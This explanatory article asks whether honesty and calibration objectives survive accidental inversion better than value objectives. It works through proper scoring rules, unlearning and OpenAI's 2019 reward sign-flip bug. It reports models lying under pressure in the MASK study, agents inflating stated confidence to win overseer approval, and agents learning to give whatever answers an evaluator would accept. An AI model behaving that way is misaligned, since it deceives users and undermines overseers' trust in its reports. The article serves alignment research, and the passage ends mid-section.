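# Are honesty and calibration objectives more robust to inversion than value objectives?

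## What it means to invert an objective

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that a training process pushes a system to increase. Two kinds are common in AI safety research. An epistemic objective rewards reports for matching the facts or the reporter's own beliefs. For example, a weather model scores higher when it gives rain a high probability on days when it rains. A value objective rewards outcomes or behaviour that people prefer, or that are good. A chatbot trained this way might score higher when its readers like the answer. An objective is inverted when the system ends up pursuing something opposed to what its developers intended. AI safety researchers ask whether epistemic objectives withstand such accidents better than value objectives.

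At least one language model has already been trained on an inverted objective by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed a model's training target, after which the model wrote fluent text of the kind people had rated worst. Developers have some choice about which kind of objective to rely on. If an inverted truthfulness objective is less dangerous than an inverted value objective, they have a reason to build truthful systems first and use them to help build good ones. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) raises this order of work as a possibility.

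### Where an objective gets its direction

A reward is a number that scores a single output. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In chess the reward is easy to compute. Nobody can write a formula for a cheerful paragraph, so developers fit one to people's judgments, a method that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, began by asking human labelers to read four continuations of a text and pick the best. They then fitted a second network, the reward model, to give the winning continuation a higher score than its rivals. Finally they trained the language model itself to maximise

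R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, r the reward model's score, π the model in training, and ρ the same model before training began. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. On average it grows as π moves further from ρ, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward incoherent text that scores highly.

This recipe works for either kind of objective. The target is a value if the labelers pick the happiest continuation, and epistemic if they pick the most accurate summary, although in that case their judgment is used in place of the facts. Other epistemic targets need no labelers. For example, a rain forecast can be scored against the next day's weather.

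### Honesty, truthfulness, accuracy and calibration

Honesty is saying what one believes to be true, and truthfulness is saying what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the words this way, as do Evans and colleagues. Evans and colleagues also call a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for the match between belief and fact. A speaker who is honest and accurate is therefore truthful, but a speaker can be truthful without being either.

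*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example of sincere error. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes this, but it is false, so he is wrong but not lying. A forecaster who studies the charts and sincerely predicts sun on a day when it rains is likewise honest, but neither accurate nor truthful. Joel Marks describes the reverse case in *The Truth about Lying*. A parent promises a child fine weather for a picnic while privately expecting rain. The parent is lying, even though the weather turns out fine and the statement is true.

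A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Suppose it rains on three days in ten in some town, and the forecaster announces 30% every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. The forecaster could also see on radar that a storm is an hour away and still announce 30%, which would be dishonest but would leave the long-run record perfectly calibrated. So rewarding calibration alone does not reward honesty or usefulness.

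Some of the literature conflates these properties. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate, which would make George dishonest. Conflating them causes problems for questions about inversion, because a training accident can reverse what a system says without changing its beliefs.

### Three kinds of inversion

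In a sign flip, the optimiser maximises the negative of the intended objective, so a system built to raise a score U lowers it as far as it can. A label flip leaves the objective intact but swaps the outcomes or preference labels that feed it. Suppose a weather archive records every wet day as dry and every dry day as wet. A model that learns from it under a good scoring rule will forecast a 30% chance of rain when the true chance is 70%.

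A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people and can continue a text in any of their voices. Training it as an assistant makes one voice the default. In a persona inversion, which can happen without a sign error in the code, the model starts to act as a character with traits opposite to the ones its developers trained, so a kind and candid assistant becomes spiteful or deceitful.

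Reinterpretation is a less visible kind of inversion, in which the objective keeps its wording, or its training scores, while the system pursues a different reading of it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. The agent may learn to predict whether the code works, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two readings earn identical scores as long as the engineer makes no mistakes in training. But when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to see, an agent that learned to predict the engineer's verdict will label the code correct.

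### Four senses of "robust"

Calling one objective "more robust" to inversion than another can mean at least four things, and the example of the forecaster with the swapped archive illustrates them all.

- Opposition: does the best behaviour under the inverted objective oppose the intended behaviour? For this forecaster it does, since high chances become low ones. Not every reversal has this result. OpenAI remarked that flipping a reward on its own would usually produce incoherent text, and gibberish is not the opposite of a cheerful paragraph.
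- Detectability: can an outside check show that an inversion has happened? A month of rain gauges would be enough here. The gauges serve as anchors, meaning cases whose right answer is known independently and which can fix the direction of an objective.
- Recoverability: can somebody reconstruct the intended information or behaviour from what the inverted system puts out? Subtract each forecast from 100% and the original is back.
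- Harm: how much damage does the inverted system do? That depends on whether its readers are planning picnics or evacuations.

These can conflict. An exactly reversed forecast is the worst result for opposition but the best for recovery, because the reversal loses no information. Detecting an inversion also doesn't always prevent harm, since it can be obvious to everyone and still be too late to stop.

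### The case for epistemic objectives

No single author makes the whole argument that epistemic objectives are the sturdier kind. Assembled from several, it has five premises.

1. Facts fix the direction from outside. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, and training repairs the fault. He saw no counterpart for a utility function, the ranking of outcomes that a system acts on. Many incompatible rankings fit the same test cases, and nothing in the world contradicts the wrong ones. Somebody who suspects a reversed forecaster can look out of the window. Somebody who suspects reversed values has to consult other people's values.

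2. A reversed forecaster leaks what it knows. To be wrong about every one of a long list of yes-or-no questions, a system almost has to know the answers, and a reader who spots the pattern can flip each one. The premise covers systematic reversal and does not extend to ordinary error. As the LessWrong essay *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* points out, bad reasoning does not produce conclusions that one can simply negate to reach the truth. Flipping also recovers the speaker's belief at most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a Sartre story in which the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta, who thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins, tells his guards to look in the cemetery. The comrade is in the cemetery. Guards who had reversed the lie would have crossed off the one right place, and would still not have heard about the cousins.

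3. Reversed reports do less harm than reversed goals. Yudkowsky, in *Hyperexistential separation*, a 2017 entry on the design of advanced AI, considered a system that holds a complete description V of what humans value. In the space of possible designs it sits right beside a system that pursues −V, and −V singles out the outcomes people would dread more than death. The remedy in *Hyperexistential separation* is to leave the full description out of early systems, so that a flipped sign has nothing so terrible to aim at. A rule for scoring forecasts meets that condition without effort. It contains no account of what people dread, and its reversal yields bad forecasts, which hurt people only when somebody acts on them.

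4. "True" is harder to reread than "good". Evans and colleagues rely on a minimal account of truth, under which the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. That leaves little to reinterpret, whereas thoughtful people have disagreed about "good" for as long as they have used the word. The advantage belongs to a narrow target. Evans and colleagues set aside "broad" truthfulness, which would include being clear and never misleading anyone with true statements, as too vague to specify precisely.

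5. Telling the truth is easier than sustaining a lie. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, offer this as the main reason to expect that a model with a separate reward for owning up to its misbehaviour will own up honestly. If they are right, the path of least effort in training runs towards honest reports. Doing a hard task well has no comparable shortcut.

### The case against

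Premise 1 leaves a gap between what a system believes and what it says. Training corrects wrong predictions by comparing them with what happened, but that comparison does not correct a system that predicts correctly and then reports something else. Ren and colleagues measured how much belief and statement can differ. They asked language models about a checkable fact in neutral terms, then put them in a situation with a reason to misstate it, and counted a lie whenever the second answer contradicted the first. In their main table, the share of lies ranged from 27% to 63%. Across 27 models, more computing power in training went with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the lie rates are out of date, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty to design decisions and fine-tuning. But that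 explanation helps the opposing case, because if honesty depends on how developers shape a model's conduct, it resembles a value more than it resembles knowledge, and the facts that correct a model's beliefs will not correct its conduct.

A forecast of rain can be checked against the weather, but a person usually has to judge whether a summary, a medical explanation or a piece of legal advice is true. Often it is the same person who would have judged whether the answer was good. Yudkowsky's essay argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors and that a system that faithfully learns from their ratings learns the errors too, which applies equally to ratings of truth. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019. On choices among four texts, where guessing would give 25% agreement, they agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries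 of Reddit posts. They had told the labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries, but the labelers seem to have checked for copied sentences instead, which is quicker, and the model learned to copy. The labelers then preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, though the researchers did not share that preference.

Copying kept the summaries accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit cases and 29 of 30 news articles, by the researchers' own count. This shortcut happened to produce accurate summaries, but the next one may not. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe. In practice, "true" then means "would pass review", although the wording of the target hasn't changed.

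Choosing a different epistemic target moves the weak point without removing it. Evans and colleagues warn that a system under pressure both to be honest and to assert a falsehood can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. This risk, which they call "strategic delusion", is one of their reasons for preferring truthfulness to honesty as a standard. But truthfulness needs an arbiter, and they concede that any arbiter we can specify will make errors and that political interests might capture it. A captured arbiter would change what "true" means for every system trained on its verdicts.

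Most of the five premises offer little protection against persona inversion. Human writing is full of swindlers, propagandists and guests who lie to be polite, so a model trained on it should be able to play a liar as readily as a villain. The simplicity of "snow is white" doesn't help, because the character understands the sentence and says something else. The effort of lying also matters less, because although an elaborate cover story that must survive a check takes a lot of effort, a one-word false answer takes no more than a one-word true one.

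Inverted honesty can cause harm. If a system says there will be no flood when one is coming, people can drown, and the more people trust the system, the greater the harm. Evans and colleagues worry that a single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people.

Inverted honesty is also harder to detect than the rain gauge example suggests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues address this by treating a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. This works if the model lies only under pressure. But if the inversion also affected its answers to neutral questions, the model would give the same false answer with and without pressure, and the test would classify it as honest but misinformed.

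## What happens when a proper scoring rule is reversed

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the stated probability and the actual outcome. It is the simplest kind of epistemic objective, and a little algebra shows what happens when it is reversed. The case for epistemic objectives assumes that a reversed forecaster's reports still reveal what it knows. For scoring rules, this is true if an accident swaps the recorded outcomes, but if the accident flips the sign of the score, the reports can lose most of that information.

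### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and reports probability p. Under the score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the forecaster receives −(1 − p)² if it rains and −p² if it stays dry, so the best possible score is 0. The forecaster doesn't know which will happen, and can only work with an average of the two, weighted by belief. Write S(p; q) for this expected score:

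S(p; q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Their zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 point when the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens, so somebody who believes 0.7 has the same expected score for reporting 0.51 as for reporting 0.7. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. It has no lower limit, and is minus infinity when an outcome that the forecaster gave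 probability 0 happens.

All these scores have a common form. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation for general outcomes in 2007. For a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper score comes from a strictly convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards:

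S(p, x) = G(p) + (x − p)G′(p)

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the two outcomes, with weights q and 1 − q, gives an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Where G is smooth, the slope of that expression as p changes is

G″(p)(q − p)

G″ is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. Because G curves upwards, G″ is never negative and never zero over a whole interval, so the expected score rises as the report approaches the belief from either side.

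G″ also has a practical meaning, which follows from the approach in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989). A market trader who can spend £20 on an awning to prevent £100 of rain damage should put it up when the chance of rain exceeds 20%. Other people have other thresholds. A proper score adds up the losses that a forecast would cause people at every threshold, and G″(c) is the weight given to people whose threshold is c. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the log score weights those close to 0 or 1 much more heavily.

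### Flipping the sign

A sign flip changes the slope to −G″(p)(q − p). The reversed score now falls as the report approaches the belief and rises as it moves away, so the honest report is the worst one available, and the best lies at one end of the scale. This is true of any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, as long as the scores at the ends are finite. For a belief of 0.7, the original expected scores are:

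| Report | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.70 | −∞ |
| 0.3 | −0.37 | −0.95 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Reversing the Brier score trains a forecaster to maximize its expected squared error. If it believes an event has a probability of 0.7, it reports 0, because reporting 0.3, the mirror image of its belief, would give only about half the expected error. It also reports 0 for every other belief above 0.5, and it reports 1 for every belief below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, reports of 0 and 1 give the same expected error.

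A reader of these reports can therefore tell only whether q is above or below 0.5. Beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same report. If the score weights thresholds unevenly, the single dividing line moves to the weighted average threshold.

Who gets hurt also depends on the thresholds. If the belief is 0.7 and the report is 0, every trader leaves the awning down. Traders with a threshold above 0.7 would have done so anyway, so the harm falls on those with lower thresholds, for whom protection is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. People deciding whether to leave a flood plain are in the same position. On most days, though, a flood is unlikely, so the reversed forecaster would report 1 and raise a false alarm. It would give the all-clear when a flood was probable.

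The reversed log score has no finite optimum, because it grows without limit as the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs approaches 0. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score therefore grows without limit as the report approaches either 0 or 1, and the report may not reveal even which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. Software that restricts reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 restores that one bit of information, because the expected score is then 4.84 at the bottom of the range and 2.07 at the top. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a Brier term to reward language models because, even without reversal, combining correctness with an unbounded log score can favour wrong answers.

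All of this assumes that training finds the best report on the whole scale, but gradient methods only follow the local slope. If the sign flips late in training, when the reports are already honest, the slope is zero because p = q, and a small random nudge determines which way each report moves. If the nudge takes a report from 0.7 to 0.71, training pushes it on up to 1. A report of 0 would score better under the reversed Brier score, but to reach it, training would have to move the report back through 0.7, where the score is worst. If nudges in both directions are equally common, the final reports carry almost no information about the beliefs. If training had started from 0.5 on every question, the slope would have moved each report to the end of the scale that scores best under the reversed rule.

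### Flipping the labels

The forecaster with the swapped archive sees rain with probability 1 − q, so a strictly proper score makes 1 − q the best report. A sign flip merges beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 into one report, but here they become 0.49 and 0.01, so a reader can recover every belief exactly. The premise about leaking describes this accident well.

Partial label flips lie between honesty and this mirror image. If each record has an independent chance e of being wrong, the archive shows rain with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so the best report is

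e + (1 − 2e)q

A forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.66 if one record in ten is wrong, and 0.34 if nine in ten are. Anyone who knows the error rate e can work out the belief q from the report. If e is unknown, one case with a known probability other than 0.5 is enough to find it. For example, if rain is certain and the forecaster reports 0.9, then e is 0.1.

At e = 1/2 every report is 0.5, so nothing can be recovered from it. When e is close to 1/2, recovery is possible but sensitive to error, because undoing the flips divides any error in the report by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.45, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten. Recovery also fails if the mistakes are not random. If a clerk mislabels only snowy days, for example, no single value of e can undo the distortion.

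If a bug reverses the sign of only a random share e of the scores, the expected objective is (1 − 2e) times the original, so the best report doesn't change as long as fewer than half the scores are reversed. With 40% reversed, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is still 0.7, although training has a weaker signal to learn from. With 60% reversed, the best report is 0, and reports lose nearly all information about the belief.

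### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting point, changes the reversed forecaster a good deal. Suppose that it chooses its report at random from a distribution π, and that the penalty pulls π towards a reference distribution ρ, which is the same for every question and so does not depend on q. The distribution that maximises the average reversed score minus β times the KL penalty is

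π(p) ∝ ρ(p) exp(−S(p; q)/β)

From the formula for S(p, x), the expected score S(p; q) equals S(p, 0) + qG′(p). Raising q therefore shrinks the weight on each report by a factor that depends on G′(p), and G′(p) is larger for higher reports. The average report changes with q at the rate

−Cov(p, G′(p))/β

The covariance is positive whenever the forecaster can make at least two different reports, because G′(p) increases with p. The average report therefore strictly decreases as the belief q increases, so a reader who knows the curve relating the two can recover q from the average report.

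With the reversed log score, if ρ is uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the average report is exactly 1 − q, which is what a label flip would produce. Individual reports, however, tend to lie near one end of the scale. The penalty must also be strong enough, because with the same ρ the reversed log score remains unbounded unless β exceeds both q and 1 − q.

In practice, it may be difficult to infer the forecaster's belief from its reports. Take a Brier forecaster that can report probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. Its average report is 7.7% when it believes 70% and 4.1% when it believes 80%. Telling those averages apart takes more than a hundred reports on each question. The inference also depends heavily on the assumption about ρ. A real reference model has some knowledge and gives higher probabilities to likelier events. This pulls reports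 towards q and works against the reversal, so the average report need not fall as q rises.

### Repairing reversed forecasts from the record

Someone with only the reports and the outcomes can still partly correct the forecasts. Suppose half of all days have a 70% chance of rain and half have a 20% chance, and the forecaster knows which are which. If the sign of the Brier score is flipped, the forecaster reports 0 on the wetter days and 1 on the drier ones. Meteorologists express the mean squared error of such forecasts as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

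- Reliability is the average squared gap between a report and how often it rained after that report. Here it is the mean of 0.7² and 0.8², which is 0.565.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate of rain. The overall rate is 45%, both groups are 25 points away from it, and 0.25² is 0.0625.
- Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, and equals 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.

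The total error is 0.565 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.75. Honest forecasts would have had the same resolution and uncertainty but a reliability term of zero, for an error of 0.185. The sign flip worsened only the reliability term, which can be fixed with a record of outcomes. A reader who notices that it rains on 70% of the "0" days and 20% of the "1" days can substitute those figures and bring the error back to 0.185.

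Negating the reports, so that each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes 0, does much worse. The error is 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2475 from announcing 45% every day, because the negated reports are too overconfident, even though they point in the right direction.

The repair worked perfectly because each report stood for a single belief. Suppose instead that the wetter days were an even mix of days with a 55% chance of rain and days with an 85% chance. An honest forecaster would separate them and lower its error to 0.174. The reversed forecaster reports 0 on all of them, so its error after the repair stays at 0.185.

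Outcomes also make this reversal easy to notice. If a forecaster reports a 0% chance of rain on five days that each have an independent 70% chance, the probability that all five stay dry is about one in four hundred. Detecting the reversal this way and repairing it both require someone to see the outcomes, so neither is possible for claims that nobody can check.

### Small changes that break properness

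A score can stop rewarding honesty without any reversal. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, studied models rewarded for agreeing with users' wrong answers. An appendix proposes a correction: subtract the absolute gap between the model's confidence in its answer and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As Sahoo notes, this penalty vanishes when confidence matches correctness exactly. But a model that is unsure whether it is right can only maximise the expected value, which is

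−q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = −q + (2q − 1)p

This is a straight line in p, so it is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report earns −0.42 on average and a report of 1 earns −0.30. The penalty is meant to discourage overconfidence, but it would reward certainty in every answer that is more likely right than wrong. Sahoo's experiments did not include the penalty, so nobody has seen this happen in practice. The flaw was already known, because for a yes-or-no event the penalty equals the "linear score" minus 1, and Gneiting and Raftery use the linear score as an example of a rule that looks appealing but isn't proper.

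A forecaster scored on absolute error also conveys no more information than one scored on the reversed Brier rule. For every belief above 0.5, the first reports 1 and the second reports 0. Replacing the square with an absolute value therefore loses as much detail as reversing the sign, though it keeps the reports on the correct side of 0.5.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that state their confidence before acting and benefit when an overseer lets them proceed. They prove that a strictly proper score stops being strictly proper when any reward that varies with the report is added to it. Suppose the Brier score has weight w and the agent also receives a bonus of v times its report. An agent with belief q then does best by reporting q + v/(2w), up to the maximum of 1. If v is a fifth of w, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.8. A reader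 who knows v and w can recover the belief from any report below 1 by subtracting v/(2w).

An approval threshold can make agents with different beliefs report the same confidence. If the overseer approves actions at a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, an agent that believes 0.7 can qualify by reporting 0.9, which raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.2², or 0.04. It will do so whenever approval is worth more than that, and so will every agent with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9. This distortion is milder than a sign flip but harder to detect. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to detect an inflation of size Δ grows as 1/Δ², so detecting half the inflation takes about four times as many observations.

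### Reversing the log score on purpose

The simplest form of machine unlearning, a common technique for language models, deliberately reverses a proper score. Unlearning aims to make a trained model forget particular texts, such as private information or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and ordinary training maximises the log score of the tokens that actually follow. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, continues training on the unwanted texts with the sign of the score flipped. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as negating the original training loss.

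The algebra predicts that such training will never settle, because the reversed log score has no finite optimum. It also gives a reason to expect incoherent text. With only two possible outcomes, making one less likely makes the other more likely, but with tens of thousands of possible tokens, making one less likely does not determine what replaces it. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, the model can keep raising the reversed objective either by lowering the raw score of the correct token or by raising that of any other. A reversed Brier score would not necessarily help, because its optimum over many outcomes puts all the probability on the one that is least likely by the model's own estimate, and text made of the least likely next words would also be gibberish.

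In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They wanted it to behave like a model that had never seen those authors, while still answering other questions. Under gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned into repeated words or gibberish. When the target was 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six training steps and then got drastically worse. Adding ordinary training on the texts to be kept did not prevent the collapse.

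Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how fast gradient ascent diverges. A model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits. For a yes-or-no event that happened, each step on the reversed log score lowers the logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the event. This amount approaches a constant as p approaches zero, so training pushes at least as hard on a fact the model has already lost as on one it partly retains. They prove that in a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a reversed Brier score, the push would instead be proportional to p(1 − p)² and would fade as p approaches zero.

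Their remedy has the same fading property. If π is the current probability of an unwanted text and ρ its probability before unlearning, negative preference optimization minimises

(2/b) log(1 + (π/ρ)^b)

where b is a positive constant. This quantity cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2π^b/(π^b + ρ^b), which begins at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With b = 1, a text that has become nine times less likely gets a weight of 0.2. The distance from the starting point then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. As b approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the missing limit. Combined with ordinary training on the other texts, the bounded version gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers elsewhere.

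That result is not entirely reassuring for somebody worried about accidental reversals. The unbounded reversal ruined the model so badly that anyone reading its output would notice. The bounded reversal left a model that writes well but gets particular facts wrong, which was the aim here but would be harder to catch if it happened by mistake.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the margin, the gap in log probability between the correct token and its strongest rival, in newer Llama 3 models. Under gradient ascent, the margin fell towards minus infinity and usefulness collapsed within tens of steps. *BLADE* (2026) replaces the reversed score with one that rewards uncertainty only up to a set level, and proves that the new score's gradient is exactly zero once the model reaches that level. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*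 (2026) examines ordinary training on the log score instead. It argues that this training converges and cannot end in a collapsed model, one that makes nearly the same narrow prediction whatever the text.

Stopping early can avoid the runaway. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent unlearns a training example in linear models and small two-layer networks, under certain assumptions. This is compatible with the collapse, which happens because gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that the right stopping time varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

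Another problem besides the missing limit, according to Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, is the statistical connection between the texts to be forgotten and the texts to be kept. Making a model worse at some ordinary English sentences makes it worse at others. They show that in logistic regression, combining ascent on the texts to be forgotten with descent on the texts to be kept can settle on a solution further from the properly retrained model than the original model was. A bound on the score would not fix this, because nothing in the example grows without limit.

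The experiments match the theory's prediction that training on the reversed score has no stopping point, and the success of bounded replacements is good evidence that the unbounded score causes much of the collapse. But the experiments did not test the claim that one bit survives. Unlearning reverses the score on a chosen set of texts that the model has already learned, and the experiments did not test whether the model's original probabilities could be recovered from its new ones.

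Yin and colleagues report something close to this reversal. They developed a stronger unlearning method that keeps lowering the probability of unwanted answers where other methods stop, and tested it against detectors that use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. A detector scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. Adding the extra step to one unlearning method lowered the average detector score from 0.889 to 0.129. This low score doesn't show that the model forgot the text, because its unusually low confidence had become a sign that it had been trained on it, and anyone could make the detector accurate by reversing its verdicts. Across all fourteen methods, the average distance from chance barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

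The knowledge often remains in the model too. When Yin and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on only twenty of the forgotten examples, much of the other forgotten material came back under all fourteen methods. This recovery requires the model's weights and some of the original answers, and a person reading the model's forecasts would have neither.

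## What happens when a value objective is reversed

A forecaster with a reversed score reports a probability at one end of the scale, while a system with a reversed value objective pursues whatever the original objective ranked lowest. How harmful that is depends on what people ranked lowest and what the system can do to bring it about. The system in the accident that OpenAI described in 2019 could only write text.

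### OpenAI's accident

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a collection of books, then taught it to continue short excerpts cheerfully. Hired labelers picked the most positive and happy continuations. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive. When the code worked, 5,000 of these comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

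While reorganising their code, OpenAI researchers introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocuous the starting excerpt was. The researchers called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they found the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line. This would help only if labelers saw new output during training, as they did in some of the project's runs, where the team kept collecting comparisons of the latest text. Even in those runs, the researchers often did not discover a drop in label quality until the run had ended.

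### Why the second flipped sign mattered

Training raises the average of the reward minus the KL penalty, r − β log(π/ρ), where π is the model in training and ρ is the reference model. The best possible policy is

π⁺(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute it into the objective. The average becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π⁺. That divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

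Negating the whole objective gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which turns the penalty for leaving natural text into a bonus. The best policy then always gives the same continuation, the one with the highest value of −r − β log ρ. Because log ρ is very negative for strings that the reference model ρ would almost never write, the bonus for nonsense far outweighs the labelers' judgments.

A second minus sign on the KL term cancels the first. The objective is then −r − β log(π/ρ), and the best policy is

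π⁻(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β)

This policy stays close to natural text and seeks out whatever the labelers liked least, which matches OpenAI's account of what its model did.

Take three continuations, with β = 0.5:

| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | Intended policy | Reversed policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful | 60% | 1 | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 8.1% | 8.7% |
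| Explicit | 1% | −3 | 0.0005% | 89.5% |

The explicit continuation rises from 1% to about 90%, because its weight grows by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. A string of nonsense with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have a probability of practically zero under both policies in the table. If only the single minus sign were present, the nonsense would score 57.6 and the explicit continuation 5.3, so the model would write only nonsense. There are many such strings, because GPT-2 can choose among about 50,000 tokens at each of 24 steps.

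The penalty also limits how rare a kind of text can be in the reference model and still become routine after a reversal. If the reference model produces some kind of text with probability q, a model that produces only that kind has a KL divergence from the reference model of at least log(1/q). For the cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10, which is enough for a model to write only a kind of text that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts.

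A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but also the benefit of training. With β = 2, the explicit continuation reaches only 5.6% under the reversed policy, while the cheerful one reaches only 72% under the intended policy. Developers still commonly include the penalty, partly to preserve fluency, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). The paper also notes that the best policy under the penalty gives bad outputs some probability whenever the reference model does. A reversal can therefore amplify any output the reference model might produce, even a rare one.

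The reversed model also retains the labelers' preferences. Squaring each reference probability and dividing by the reversed probability gives

ρ²/π⁻ ∝ ρ exp(r/β)

which is the intended policy. For the table, the three results are about 20, 1.8 and 0.0001, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives back the intended column. A sign flip in a Brier score without a penalty merges many beliefs into one report, but here the penalty preserves the whole ranking.

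But recovery requires the probabilities from both models, and a reversed model that has finished learning. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap between their trained models and the best policy after two million continuations. Someone who reads only the reversed model's text sees mostly explicit passages, and would need a great many samples to learn how the labelers ranked everything else.

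This algebra is the same whether or not the reward represents a value. If the labelers had picked the most accurate summary instead of the happiest continuation, the same bug would have favoured fluent summaries with as many errors as possible. The type of objective matters only because it determines which outputs rank lowest.

### Flipped preference labels

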